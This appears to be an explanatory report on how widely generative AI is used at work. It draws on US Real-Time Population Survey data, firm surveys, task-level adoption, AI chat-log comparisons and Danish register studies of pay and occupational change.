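# How broadly generative AI is spreading at work: economists' evidence from surveys and registers

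## How many American workers use generative AI, and for how many hours

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio, video or code in response to prompts. The best-known products are OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. By December 2024, ChatGPT alone had more than 300 million weekly users, and economists had begun to measure how far generative AI had spread at work and whether it had changed what people produce and earn. They asked early on whether use was spreading through the whole workforce or staying with a few heavy users. Total hours of use could be about the same whether one worker in ten uses a tool all day or every worker uses it for 45 minutes a day, but the consequences for jobs and pay would be quite different.

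The adoption rate is the share of a group that uses generative AI, and it depends on the time window. In November 2024, 31% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs at all, 26% had used it for work in the previous week, and 9% had used it every workday. Intensity of use is how much adopters use it, in hours or as a share of working hours.

Surveys of workers reach both users and non-users and cover every product, but they depend on respondents' memory and honesty. Surveys of firms record what managers know and plan, so they miss employees who use a chatbot without telling anyone. One such survey, the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*, found that most firms in its district expect little or no AI-related change in staffing over the next year. Register data, meaning government administrative records, give pay, hours and occupation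 without relying on anyone's memory, but they contain nothing about AI use until researchers link them to a survey. Chat-log data are AI companies' records of conversations, sorted by the kind of task they appear to serve. They capture real use in detail, but Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, point out that they contain no non-users and usually omit the user's occupation. Researchers therefore cannot compute an adoption rate from chat logs alone.

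### The Real-Time Population Survey

Most of what economists know about American workers' use of generative AI comes from the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), an online labour survey of adults aged 18–64 that has run since 2020. Alexander Bick of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Adam Blandin of Vanderbilt University and David Deming of Harvard University added questions about it in 2024. They ran a pilot that June and, since August 2024, have put the questions to about 5,000 people every quarter, roughly 3,500 of whom have jobs.

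The respondents come from a commercial panel of about 15 million people run by the survey company Qualtrics, and they receive a share of the $5.50 that each completed survey costs. Because the panel is not a random sample, Qualtrics aims its invitations to match the country's population on characteristics such as sex, age, education, income and region. The economists then weight the answers to match the Current Population Survey (CPS), the government's monthly labour force survey, whose questions and timing the RPS copies. They use a method called raking, which adjusts the weights to match the CPS on one characteristic at a time and repeats the cycle until the sample matches on all of them, including occupation.

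Bick, Blandin and Deming describe their survey questions in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). Respondents read a short definition of generative AI with examples (ChatGPT, Gemini and the image generator Midjourney), and those with jobs then answer "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The wording follows a question about computers that the Current Population Survey first asked in 1984. Users then report how many workdays they used generative AI in the previous week and how long they actively used it on those days.

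Workers report both the number of days they used generative AI and the time they spent using it each day in ranges, so their answers give only a lower and an upper bound on hours. For example, someone who worked 40 hours over five days and used generative AI on several but not all of them, for 15 to 60 minutes on each of those days, could have used it for as little as 1.3% of the week (two days of 15 minutes) or as much as 10% (four days of an hour). The published series uses the midpoint, as Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) explain in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*. Because the bounds are wide, at 6.0% and 24.9% of users' working hours assisted in November 2024, the level of the series deserves much less confidence than its direction.

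To measure time savings, the survey reminds users how many hours they worked last week and asks how many "additional hours of work" they would have needed to get the same amount done without generative AI. The answers range from less than one hour to more than four.

### Adoption since August 2024

The figures that first made the survey known have since been revised upward. The St. Louis Fed blog post *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (September 2024) reported that 39.4% of adults used generative AI and 28.1% of workers used it for their jobs. At that time the survey first asked respondents whether they had heard of generative AI, and anyone who said no skipped the rest of the questions. In August 2025 Bick, Blandin and Deming gave a random group of respondents the old sequence and asked the others about use straight away. The share who said they had heard of generative AI was 79.6% under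 the old sequence and 88.4% under the new one. In the 2026 journal version of the paper, they suggest that some people had said no to shorten the survey. They reweighted the earlier waves to match, which raised the August 2024 figures to 44.6% of adults and 33.3% of workers.

The share of workers using generative AI rose by 12 percentage points, from a corrected 33% to 45% in May 2026. Using the original 28% instead would give a rise of 17 points, five of which come from the correction.

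The same three economists publish the corrected series in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's public database. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026) covers adults, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026) covers workers, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026) covers hours saved. The last row of the table comes from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*.

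| Wave | Adults, any use (%) | Workers, any use for work (%) | Hours saved, as % of all work hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 (August) | 44.6 | 33.3 | not asked |
| Q4 2024 (November) | 46.3 | 31.0 | 1.4 |
| Q1 2025 | 48.0 | 32.7 | 1.6 |
| Q2 2025 | 51.9 | 35.1 | 1.8 |
| Q3 2025 (August) | 54.5 | 37.4 | 1.7 |
| Q4 2025 (November) | 55.9 | 40.7 | 2.0 |
| Q1 2026 (February) | 57.9 | 43.4 | 2.2 |
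| Q2 2026 (May) | 61.8 | 45.2 | 2.2 |
| Q3 2026 (August) | 60.8 | about 44 | 2.1 |

Use at work barely changed in the first half-year, then rose by two to three percentage points a quarter. The adult series fell for the first time in August 2026. The fall is too small to tell us much, because with about 3,500 workers in a wave, sampling error alone can shift the work figure by more than 1.5 percentage points either way.

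The tracker's August page gives a headline figure of 40.5% for workers, but a comparison with personal computers further down puts adoption at work at about 44%. The lower figure is probably use in the last week, because it fits the last-week figures in the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which are 28.2% for August 2024 and 39.2% for May 2026. If so, the share of workers who had used generative AI in the past week kept rising in August while the share who used it at all slipped.

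### Hours of use and the heavy users

According to the FRED Blog, the share of all American working hours assisted by generative AI rose by about half, from 4.1% to 6.3%, by May 2026. The tracker's figure for August 2026 is 5.3%.

Nearly all of the growth up to May came from new users. In November 2024, people who had used generative AI in the past week spent about 15.5% of their working hours with it, taking the midpoint of the bounds. Dividing the May 2026 share of hours by the share of workers who had used it in the past week gives 16%. Both figures amount to a little over six hours of a 40-hour week. They give little support, at least on average, to the FRED Blog's conclusion that existing users are using the technology more heavily. Time savings were also roughly 5.5% of users' hours at both dates.

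It is slightly odd that the average stayed flat over eighteen months in which the tools improved so much. Experienced users may be doing more with them while newcomers start light and pull the average down, but the published averages don't separate the two groups. Workers in computer and mathematical occupations may also be using AI more heavily, since the assisted share of all hours there rose from 9.2% in November 2024 to 15.1% in May 2026, with most of the increase in the last two quarters.

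Heavy users account for a good part of the hours. In November 2024, about two-thirds of those who used generative AI every workday spent an hour or more a day on it, and 23% spent more than four hours. Among people who had used it on only one day that week, nearly four in five spent less than an hour. The daily users who spent more than four hours made up about 2% of all workers. If they averaged six hours of an eight-hour day, they accounted for over a third of all AI-assisted work hours in the country. This estimate is rough and rests on fewer than a hundred respondents, but it suggests that adoption was already broad while the hours were still concentrated among a small group of workers.

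Gallup found a similar pattern in a much larger poll. According to The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026), it asked 23,717 employed adults in early 2026 how often they used AI of any kind in their role. Half used it at least a few times a year, 28% at least a few times a week and 13% daily.

### From hours saved to productivity

The St. Louis Fed post *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (February 2025) reported that users had saved 5.4% of their working hours in November 2024, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Non-users save nothing by definition, so the figure for the whole workforce is the users' savings multiplied by their share of workers: 5.4% × 0.26 ≈ 1.4%. The post put the share of workers who had used generative AI in the previous week at 21.8%, which would give only 1.2%. The published 1.4% fits the roughly 26% who then said they used it for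 work at all. After the correction for question order, the share who had used it in the previous week is also 26%, which gives 1.4% as well.

Turning hours into output takes a model. Bick, Blandin and Deming use a standard production function, in which output depends on capital and on hours of labour, with each worker's hours counted in proportion to the wage. If workers put the time they save into more work, output rises by approximately

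ΔY/Y ≈ (1 − α) × (Σ sᵢwᵢ / Σ ℓᵢwᵢ)

where sᵢ is the hours that worker i saves, ℓᵢ the hours that worker i works, wᵢ the worker's wage relative to the average, and 1 − α labour's share of production costs. Weighting by wages raises the estimate, because users earn more than non-users: for November 2024 it turns 1.4% into 2.1%. Multiplying by a labour share of 0.57 brings the gain down to 1.2%.

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) updated the estimate in November 2025 in a post titled *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*. According to Quality Digest, they pooled the survey waves from early 2025, found savings of 1.6% of all work hours and derived a productivity gain of up to 1.3%. With the same labour share, that gain implies wage-weighted savings of about 2.3%.

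The estimate is an "up to" figure because, in the model, workers put every saved hour back into production. In practice, someone who finishes a report early without the boss knowing may take the time off, which adds nothing to output. The February post makes this point and warns that the gains may not show up in productivity statistics for now.

### How far to trust the answers

People who fill in online surveys for money may be more comfortable with technology than other people, and weighting by age or education does not remove that difference. The RPS matches government surveys on several measures that were not targeted, such as earnings, job tenure and work from home, but none of these measures technical skill. The only check that comes close is field of study, and it is less reassuring because computing, mathematics and statistics is the most over-represented field among graduates in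 the sample.

Comparisons with other surveys of AI use are more relevant. In December 2024 the economists asked their questions in another online panel, the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes, and got 27.1% of workers, compared with 26.5% in the RPS (both before the correction). That panel could share the same bias because it is also online. The Pew Research Center, which drew its sample from postal addresses and included people without internet access, found in February 2024 that 27% of adults under 65 had ever used ChatGPT, compared with 29% in the RPS later that year. The correction has since raised the RPS figure to 32%, which widens the gap, although use had at least six months to grow between the two surveys. A modest upward bias remains possible, but a large one looks unlikely.

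The surveys also miss some use, because generative AI is now built into search engines, word processors and customer databases, and workers who do not notice it will not report it. About 14% of adults in the 2024 waves named an embedded product such as Microsoft Copilot, but that figure includes only those who knew what they were using. If this were the only error, the adoption rates would be a lower bound.

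The time-savings figures are the weakest part of the survey, since respondents have to imagine the same week without generative AI. In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, experienced software developers believed AI tools had made them faster when they had actually taken longer. The slowdown is a historical result, since those tools are long out of date. The misjudgement is still relevant because the lowest answer to the RPS question is a saving of less than an hour, which leaves no option for a user whom the tool slowed down. The November 2024 answers imply that an hour with generative AI raises output in that hour by about 30%, close to the 27% average from several randomised experiments. This agreement supports the survey's estimate of a typical gain on suitable tasks, but it gives less support to any one worker's estimate.

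### Why surveys of firms give lower numbers

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers firms rather than workers, put adoption at 5.4% of firms in February 2024, up from 3.7% two months earlier. Six months later the RPS found that a third of workers used generative AI for their jobs, which is more compatible with the Census figure than it looks.

Informal use explains part of the gap. Bick, Blandin and Deming think that much early adoption was employees trying free or cheap tools on their own, as office workers did with online file storage in the early 2010s before their employers bought it. Managers may not know about this use, or may not count it as use by the firm.

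The share of firms using generative AI can be much lower than the share of workers whose employer uses it, because it counts a corner shop the same as a national bank. Suppose nine firms have five employees each, a tenth has 955, and only the large one has adopted the technology. Then 10% of firms have adopted it, but more than 95% of workers have an employer that uses it. In the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which questions senior managers, 54% of the labour force works at firms that use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, according to futureproof.work's *Generative AI Transforming the American Workforce*, a summary of a Federal Reserve report. Many people at such firms do not use the technology themselves, and the same summary puts workers' own use at 41% in November 2025.

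## How use is spread across occupations and tasks

If about 45% of American workers use generative AI, they could be concentrated in a few occupations or spread evenly across all of them. To find out which, Bick and colleagues asked workers which parts of their jobs they use it for. They pooled responses from nearly 14,000 workers across four waves of the RPS, from August 2025 to May 2026.

The survey takes its tasks from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes what people in each occupation do. O*NET contains about 2,000 detailed work activities, or tasks, which is too many to ask each respondent about. Workers therefore type in their job title and choose the closest match from a list of occupations. The survey then shows them the ten tasks that O*NET rates as most important for that occupation, and they tick the ones they do, 4.7 on average. Those who use generative AI for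 work also tick the tasks it regularly helps them with.

The answers give adoption rates for occupations and tasks. An occupation's rate is the share of its workers who use generative AI for their jobs at all, and a task's rate is the share of workers doing that task who regularly use generative AI for it. Both are fairly stable from wave to wave, with correlations of about 0.8 for occupations and 0.75 for tasks. The method misses tasks outside the top ten and doesn't measure how much time a task takes.

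### Widespread but shallow

| Adoption rate | Occupations above it (%) | Tasks above it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 81 | 43 |
| 50% | 40 | 2.8 |
| 70% | 16 | 0 |

The occupation column shows shares of workers, because the economists weight each occupation by the number of people in it. Four in five workers are in occupations where at least a fifth of people use generative AI, and two in five are in occupations where most do. Bick and colleagues call this pattern "widespread but shallow". "Shallow" describes the tasks better than the occupations, since hardly any task has a majority of users.

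Adoption is highest among computer and information research scientists, at 87%, with chief executives at 80% and software developers at 79%. Receptionists (8%) and animal caretakers (5%) are at the low end. The leading tasks are reading documents for technical information and preparing research reports, both at about 61%. Nobody reported using generative AI to drive a truck or collect specimens from patients.

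The exact rankings are somewhat uncertain because an occupation or task needs only 20 respondents to be included. If the true rate for a task were 5%, a sample of 20 would contain no users more than a third of the time. The reported rate for recording service or repair work is zero, which is hard to believe for a task that involves filling in forms.

An occupation's adoption rate can pass 80% when no task reaches 70%, because workers may use generative AI for different tasks. Suppose ten programmers each have five tasks, and nine of them use generative AI for three tasks each, but not all for the same three. The occupation's adoption rate is 90%, while the average rate for its tasks is 54% (27 of 50 combinations of worker and task).

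### Why people in the same job differ

Occupation explains less than 18% of the variation in whether workers use generative AI. Which task it is explains 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for a given task. Adding age, sex, race and education raises this to 13%, but adding a separate term for each individual raises it to 44%.

Part of that jump arises almost automatically, because more than half of the workers in these waves did not use generative AI for their jobs at all and so count as non-users for every task they do. Some respondents may also tick boxes more freely than others. Even so, people who do much the same work clearly differ a great deal in how they use generative AI, and standard demographics explain little of the difference.

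Bick and colleagues describe the choice with a simple model. Worker i uses generative AI for task t if the productivity gain exceeds the cost of adopting it:

gₜ > μₜ + ξᵢ + εᵢₜ

Here gₜ is the gain, μₜ a barrier that everyone doing the task faces (such as a rule against sharing confidential data), ξᵢ a barrier specific to the worker, and εᵢₜ the remainder. If people learn from experience, using generative AI for one task should lower ξᵢ and make them more likely to use it for others. But people with a low ξᵢ to begin with also start earlier and gain more experience, so experience and use would be correlated even if nobody learned anything.

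The economists tried three ways around this. They first compared people who had already been using generative AI six months earlier with more recent adopters, holding constant occupation, age, sex and the number of tasks they do. The experienced users used it for 0.43 more tasks, about 9% of the tasks an average worker does. Early adopters are probably keener, though, so this figure likely overstates the effect of experience.

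The next comparison is between workers who share a task but differ in their other tasks. For example, two office managers might both draw up schedules, but one also analyses data, for which many people use generative AI, while the other arranges deliveries, for which almost nobody does. If the first is more likely to use it for scheduling too, using it for data analysis may be the reason. To exclude the effect of a worker's own enthusiasm for the technology, the economists predict each worker's use on other tasks from how often other people use generative AI for those tasks. With this method, a 10-point rise in use on the other tasks goes with a 7.0-point rise on the task in question, or 5.4 points when they compare only workers in the same broad occupational group.

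This works only if people with similar jobs do not choose their tasks based on how much they like such tools. Comparing workers within broad occupational groups is a weak safeguard, since physicians and licensed practical nurses belong to the same group. When the economists compare workers in the same detailed occupation, the estimate drops to 1.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to +8. They call that estimate unreliable because these workers do such similar tasks that little variation remains. They are right, but the lack of variation also means that the larger estimates come mostly from comparing different occupations, where self-selection is hardest to rule out.

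People who use generative AI at work are 37 percentage points more likely to use it outside work too. When the economists predict work use from a person's mix of tasks, the estimated effect is 50 points, give or take 25. The same doubt about self-selection applies, and people who read and analyse documents for a living may simply have more such work to do at home.

Learning from experience is a plausible explanation for all three results, but the size of its effect is uncertain. An employer that buys licences and offers training could also lead its staff to start using the technology for many tasks at once. If learning had a strong effect, established users would be expected to spend more time with the technology as they found new uses for it. Average hours per user are flat and show no such increase, although newcomers who use it less may be holding the average down.

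### Exposure scores and actual use

Before anyone had measured adoption task by task, economists relied on exposure scores, which they used to predict how much AI could assist an occupation or task without data on actual use. The scores by Eloundou and colleagues (2024), for example, are based on judgements of whether a language model at the level of GPT-4 could at least double productivity in a task. There are several versions, which assume more or less capable AI.

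These scores vary widely in how well they match actual use. The version by Eloundou and colleagues that assumes the most capable AI explains 50% of the variation in adoption across occupations and 44% across tasks, but their most cautious version explains under 5% and 7%. A 2021 score by Felten and colleagues does best for occupations, at 53%, while an early machine-learning score from 2018 explains less than 1%. Even the best scores explain under 9% of the differences in adoption between individual workers.

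Bick and colleagues then looked for the occupations where use differs most from what exposure predicts. They fitted a line through the data to predict each occupation's adoption rate from its exposure score.

| Occupation | Predicted adoption (%) | Actual adoption (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54 | 8 |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61 | 17 |
| Bank tellers | 52 | 18 |
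| Customer service representatives | 61 | 30 |
| Chief executives | 52 | 80 |
| Special education teachers | 39 | 71 |
| Construction equipment operators | 20 | 61 |

Clerical jobs make up most of the occupations with less use than predicted. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* also notes that several clerical occupations rank high on potential exposure but low on current use. Confidential records, fixed procedures and limited technical skills could all limit these workers' use. Many of the occupations with more use than predicted give people freedom over how they do their work, which may let them experiment. These explanations are reasonable, but the survey doesn't test them.

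The list of high users also partly reflects the method. The fitted line peaks at about 61%, so every occupation with higher adoption counts as under-predicted, including most computing jobs. Construction equipment operators seem more likely to be on the list by chance, because the sample was small, though they may well use chatbots for paperwork and fault-finding.

AI can affect clerks' jobs even if their own use of it is low. If a company's website chatbot answers customers, for example, its customer service representatives may never use the software that does part of their former work. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, make a similar point about data from AI platforms, which capture help given to active users more directly than the replacement of workers. The survey has the same limitation, because its respondents have jobs and describe the tasks they still do.

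In Germany, too, Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Exposure* that prominent exposure scores were only weakly related to the AI use that employees reported in a representative survey. They argue that adoption depends on whether AI is profitable compared with the worker who would otherwise do the task. Even if AI does a job well, a firm has little reason to use it when it is costly and the employee is productive relative to the wage.

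Their index of this comparative advantage accounts for almost 60% of the variation in use across occupations, against 14% for a model based on exposure alone. But they infer the cost of using AI from the tasks for which workers have already adopted it, so the index is partly built from the adoption it is meant to explain. Predicting later adoption would be a more demanding test. Comparative advantage still fits the case of the receptionists better than exposure does. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (2026), also based on a representative German survey, finds that 64% of employees use AI tools but only 20% use them frequently.

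### Why chat logs look more concentrated

Chat logs from the AI companies show a different pattern. Anthropic's *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) sorted more than four million conversations with Claude by task and found that software development and writing made up nearly half of all use. OpenAI has published similar data for ChatGPT in a study that Deming co-wrote. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) analysed 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot.

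To compare these sources with the survey, Bick and colleagues grouped the tasks into 332 categories and calculated each category's share of all use. In the survey, a "use" is one worker using generative AI for one task.

| Share of AI use (%) | RPS | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest tasks together | 22.2 | 46.0 | 53.0 | 60.8 |
| Designing computer systems or applications | 2.0 | 16.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
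| Editing written materials | 0.1 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 1.6 |
| Gathering information from physical or electronic sources | 0.5 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 23.2 |
| Directing an organisation's operations | 4.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The logs differ from each other almost as much as they differ from the survey. Designing computer systems is the largest task in Anthropic's data but has a share near zero in the other two. Task rankings match better than task shares across the sources. The correlation between the survey and the Anthropic data is 0.57 for rankings and 0.34 for shares. A few tasks with very large shares account for most of the differences between sources.

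One reason is that a share of chats and a share of users are different quantities. If ωₜ is the share of all work that task t makes up, aₜ its adoption rate and nₜ the number of chats it takes, its share of all chats is

cₜ = ωₜaₜnₜ / Σₛ ωₛaₛnₛ

where the sum covers all tasks. The survey's version leaves out n, so that each worker using generative AI for a task counts once.

Suppose that 10 workers in a firm of 100 write code and the other 90 write reports. Eight of the coders use generative AI and have 50 chats a week each, while 40 of the report writers use it and have five each. Coding then accounts for 400 of the 600 chats (67%), but coders are only eight of the 48 users (17%). Coding's share of chats would be the same if only four coders used AI but had 100 chats each. In that second case, the share would still not change if every user doubled their chats, or if adoption doubled in both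 groups, so chat shares alone cannot show how much the technology has raised output overall.

OpenAI counts every message as a chat, whereas Anthropic counts a whole conversation once, so long coding sessions alone cannot explain the 16.7% in Anthropic's data.

Classification adds a separate distortion, because O*NET tasks often combine an activity with its purpose in a particular occupation. When an economics professor asks a chatbot to help analyse data, the matching O*NET task is researching topics in the professor's field. A classifier that sees only the text is likely to choose a generic task that belongs to other occupations, such as analysing data to identify trends. The same probably happens with editing, which accounts for 15.1% of OpenAI's chats although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations where O*NET lists it as a task. Bick and colleagues acknowledge that researchers at OpenAI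 have since begun to label such widely shared tasks as generic, which addresses part of the objection.

The people who use a platform also differ from the workforce. According to Yin and Ogut, computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of those through its enterprise channel, but 3.4% of American employment. Anthropic sorts both sets of conversations the same way, so the gap between the two channels reflects who uses them and for what. The comparison with employment is less reliable because researchers infer users' occupations from their tasks, so an accountant's request for a short script can count towards programming.

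The choice of AI usage data affects later research. Yin and Ogut estimated how employment changed after 2022 in occupations with more AI use, varying only the source of the usage data. The estimate was negative with Claude's consumer conversations, and slightly positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero with its enterprise conversations.

The logs and the survey agree more closely on breadth than the concentrated shares suggest. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, analysed about 15 million interactions with Google's AI products from April 2026 and found that people use AI for work in occupations that cover 88% of American employment. They call this use shallow because in the median occupation with any use, people use AI for only 21% of the tasks. A task counts once 25 users worldwide have used AI for it, which is a low threshold for a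 product with hundreds of millions of users, so the measure doesn't show whether most workers who do the task have ever tried AI for it.

### What coding's share means

The survey also has a weakness, because its task question counts a programmer who works with AI all day the same as a colleague who uses it briefly each week. Chat logs give heavy users more weight, so they are better for finding where most of the activity takes place. The survey's 2.0% for designing computer systems therefore probably understates coding's share of total use, and it also leaves out coding that falls under other tasks.

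In May 2026, workers in computer and mathematical occupations used generative AI for 15.1% of their working hours, compared with 6.3% for the whole workforce. If they make up 3.4% of employment and work average hours, they account for about 8% of all AI-assisted work time (3.4% × 15.1 / 6.3). That is more than twice their share of jobs, but workers in other occupations still account for over 90% of the assisted hours.

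The estimate covers only the time people actively spend with the tools. A coding agent, which can write and test software for hours after a single instruction, may use a lot of computing power while its user does something else. Coding could therefore dominate AI companies' traffic even though most people who use generative AI at work are not programmers.

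## What Danish pay records show about workers who use chatbots

American surveys show who uses generative AI, but they rely on users' own reports of what they gain from it. Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, can link a worker's survey answers to register data on their pay. Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago and Emilie Vestergaard of the University of Copenhagen used these linked data to study whether workers who use AI chatbots have fared differently from similar workers who don't since ChatGPT's release.

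Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, describe surveys from late 2023 and late 2024. For each, Statistics Denmark invited 115,000 people in 11 occupations through the digital mailbox that every Dane has. The sample covers teachers, journalists, software developers, accountants, financial advisers, office clerks, legal professionals, and workers in marketing, human resources, IT support and customer support. The economists chose these occupations because exposure scores suggested that chatbots could save time on at least one of their tasks. They picked workplaces at random and invited everyone there in the relevant occupation, so they can compare whole workplaces as well as individuals.

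They report about 25,000 valid and complete answers to each survey, but their response table lists 25,241 complete answers for 2024 and only 18,109 for the main 2023 survey. The pay results rely mainly on the 2024 survey, from which they matched 24,796 workers to the registers.

The survey's response rate was about 22%, so people interested in AI could be over-represented. To test for this, the economists randomly varied the prize for taking part from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. The largest prize raised the response rate from 20% to 23% and changed reported chatbot use by no more than two percentage points. This is reassuring, but because the response rate rose so little, it is weak evidence about the 77% who still did not respond.

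The study uses register data up to December 2024, which cover every employee's jobs month by month. Danish firms can hire and fire cheaply, and most workers in the sample negotiate with their employer every year, so pay had time to change.

### Who started first

Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) report in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* that 41% of workers in the 2023 survey had used ChatGPT for work about a year after its release. The share was about 64% among marketing specialists and journalists, but below 20% among financial advisers and accountants, who handle sensitive information.

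Women were 16 percentage points less likely to have used ChatGPT than men in the same occupation. The gap was still 12 points between colleagues at the same workplace with the same mix of tasks. The share of workers who had used it was seven points lower for each additional ten years of age. Users had also earned slightly more than their colleagues in 2022, before they could have used ChatGPT, so a simple comparison of pay would attribute to the chatbot an advantage they already had.

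Among workers who thought ChatGPT could halve the time a task took, only 23% planned to use it in the next two weeks. Of those who did not, 42% said they needed training and 36% said their employer restricted use. Humlum and Vestergaard also gave a random group of workers experts' estimates of the time ChatGPT could save. The estimates changed what these workers believed but had no effect on whether they used ChatGPT.

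### Employers, new tasks and saved time

By late 2024, roughly 60% of the matched workers had used a chatbot for work at least once. Employers had also become much more welcoming of chatbots. About 43% of workers said their employer encouraged chatbot use, 21% said their employer allowed it, and 6% said their employer banned it.

Where employers provided no chatbot, training or encouragement, 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work and 7% used one daily. The share who had ever used one at work was 57% where employers only provided a company chatbot, 69% where they only offered training and 76% where they only encouraged use. Where employers did all three, 93% had used a chatbot and 28% did so daily. These figures compare workers of the same occupation, age, sex and experience.

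Employers did not choose their policies at random, though. A manager may well encourage chatbots because many employees already use them, and keen users may be more likely to notice a policy. Humlum and Vestergaard address the problem of who notices by using coworkers' reports of the employer's policy instead, which gives similar results. It is harder to rule out that managers are responding to existing use, although firms' age, size, productivity and ownership explain very little of the difference between those that encourage chatbots and those that don't.

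Users saved about 3% of their working hours on average, ranging from 0.7% among teachers to 6.1% among marketing professionals. This is lower than the American figure of 5.4%, partly because the Danish average includes anyone who has ever used a chatbot at work. Of those who saved time, 85% used some of it for other tasks, about 30% spent more time on the same tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. Respondents could give more than one answer.

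Chatbots also created work. About 8% of users whose employers had no chatbot initiative had taken on new tasks, and the share was roughly twice as high where employers had one. Some of these tasks involved producing drafts or ideas. Of the AI-related tasks, about 35% involved checking AI output or keeping its use within the rules, and another 26% involved fitting the tools into existing work. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported extra work because of chatbots, largely from monitoring and responding to pupils' use of AI.

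### How difference-in-differences works

Humlum and Vestergaard use difference-in-differences to separate the effect of chatbots from the advantages users already had. This method compares the change in one group's pay with the change in another's.

Suppose that in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, future users earned 42,000 kroner a month and everyone else earned 40,000. By December 2024, users earn 44,100 and the others 42,000. Both groups' pay has risen by 5%, and users still earn 5% more than non-users, as they did at the start, so neither figure shows an effect of chatbots. The estimated effect is the difference between the two groups' pay growth, which here is zero. If users' pay had risen by 7%, to 44,940 kroner, the estimate would be two percentage points.

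In simplified form, the economists estimate

log yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜXᵢ + βₜAᵢ + εᵢₜ

where yᵢₜ is worker i's pay in month t and αᵢ stands for everything permanent about the worker, such as ability. Xᵢ contains occupation, age, sex and experience, whose influence λₜ can vary from month to month. Aᵢ is 1 for users and 0 for non-users, and εᵢₜ is the remainder. The result of interest is βₜ, the change in the pay gap between users and non-users since November 2022.

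The method assumes that the two groups' pay would have grown at the same rate without chatbots. Nobody can observe that, but the records from January 2021 onwards show whether their pay was growing at the same rate before ChatGPT existed.

### Pay and hours

Users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than comparable non-users at workplaces without encouragement. Users without encouragement earned about 4% more. Both gaps existed before ChatGPT's release, and neither changed noticeably afterward. The month-by-month estimates rule out an effect on pay larger than 3% in either direction.

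Humlum and Vestergaard get the paper's headline bound of 2% by averaging their estimates over each year and removing a trend, since users' pay was already growing slightly faster before ChatGPT. But they estimate that trend over the whole period, including the two years after the release, so the method would treat part of any slowly building effect as trend and remove it. They acknowledge this problem for their estimates of occupational switching, but it applies to pay as well, which makes the 3% bound safer.

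The records also show no effect on hourly wages, hours or the chance of having a job. The results are the same for daily users, for people who started in the first year and for those who save more than an hour on days when they use a chatbot. Total hours have changed by about the same amount at workplaces that encourage chatbots as at other workplaces, and the estimates again rule out effects above 2%. No single occupation shows a significant effect on pay, but those estimates are much less precise.

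A 2% bound still allows a modest gain in pay. If users save 3% of their hours and employers pass on a third of that, pay rises by 1%, which is too little for this study to detect. The result for people who report saving more than an hour a day is more informative, since an hour is an eighth of a normal working day. Some of these people may overestimate the time they save, or their employers may not know about it. Workers may also accept the same pay for easier work.

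The workers' own view matches the records. Asked directly whether chatbots had affected their earnings, 97.7% of users and 99.5% of non-users said no.

### More changes of occupation

Chatbot users changed occupation more often than non-users. Between November 2022 and December 2024, users' hours in their current occupation rose by about 4% of a full-time job more than non-users' hours did. The pattern was strongest among IT support specialists and, to some extent, office clerks, whose jobs do not require a licence. It was absent among teachers and accountants, who need years of formal education.

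Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots may help people enter occupations in which they lack experience. They cite the absence of a gap before November 2022 as evidence against the idea that users were simply more inclined to change jobs. But the causation could still run the other way, because people who have just started a job may have more reason to ask a chatbot for help. People who moved in 2023 or 2024 would still have been newcomers when the survey asked about chatbots, while those who moved in 2021 would not.

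The earnings of chatbot users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. This is weak evidence about the effect of chatbots, because the other workers include everyone who stayed in the same occupation, and people often change occupation for better pay. Comparing these users with non-users who also changed occupation would be more useful.

### How the paper changed

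The study first became known as *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. In that version, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) ruled out effects above 1% on earnings and hours. The National Bureau of Economic Research lists both it and *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* as working paper 33777, so citations to the same number can refer to different results.

| | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
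|---|---|---|
| Pay records end | June 2024 | December 2024 |
| Average effects ruled out | above 1% | above 2% |
| Workplaces compared by | share of workers using chatbots | whether the employer encourages use |
| Average time saved by users | 2.8% of hours | 3.0% of hours |
| Main emphasis | small effects | reorganised work |

Both versions use the same two surveys, so the newer one adds six months of pay records but no newer information on who uses chatbots. The change in method is a likely reason the bound widened. The 2026 version compares users with a narrower group, non-users whose employers do not encourage chatbots, and removes the earlier trend in pay. The estimates still centre on zero, so the wider bound does not mean an effect has appeared.

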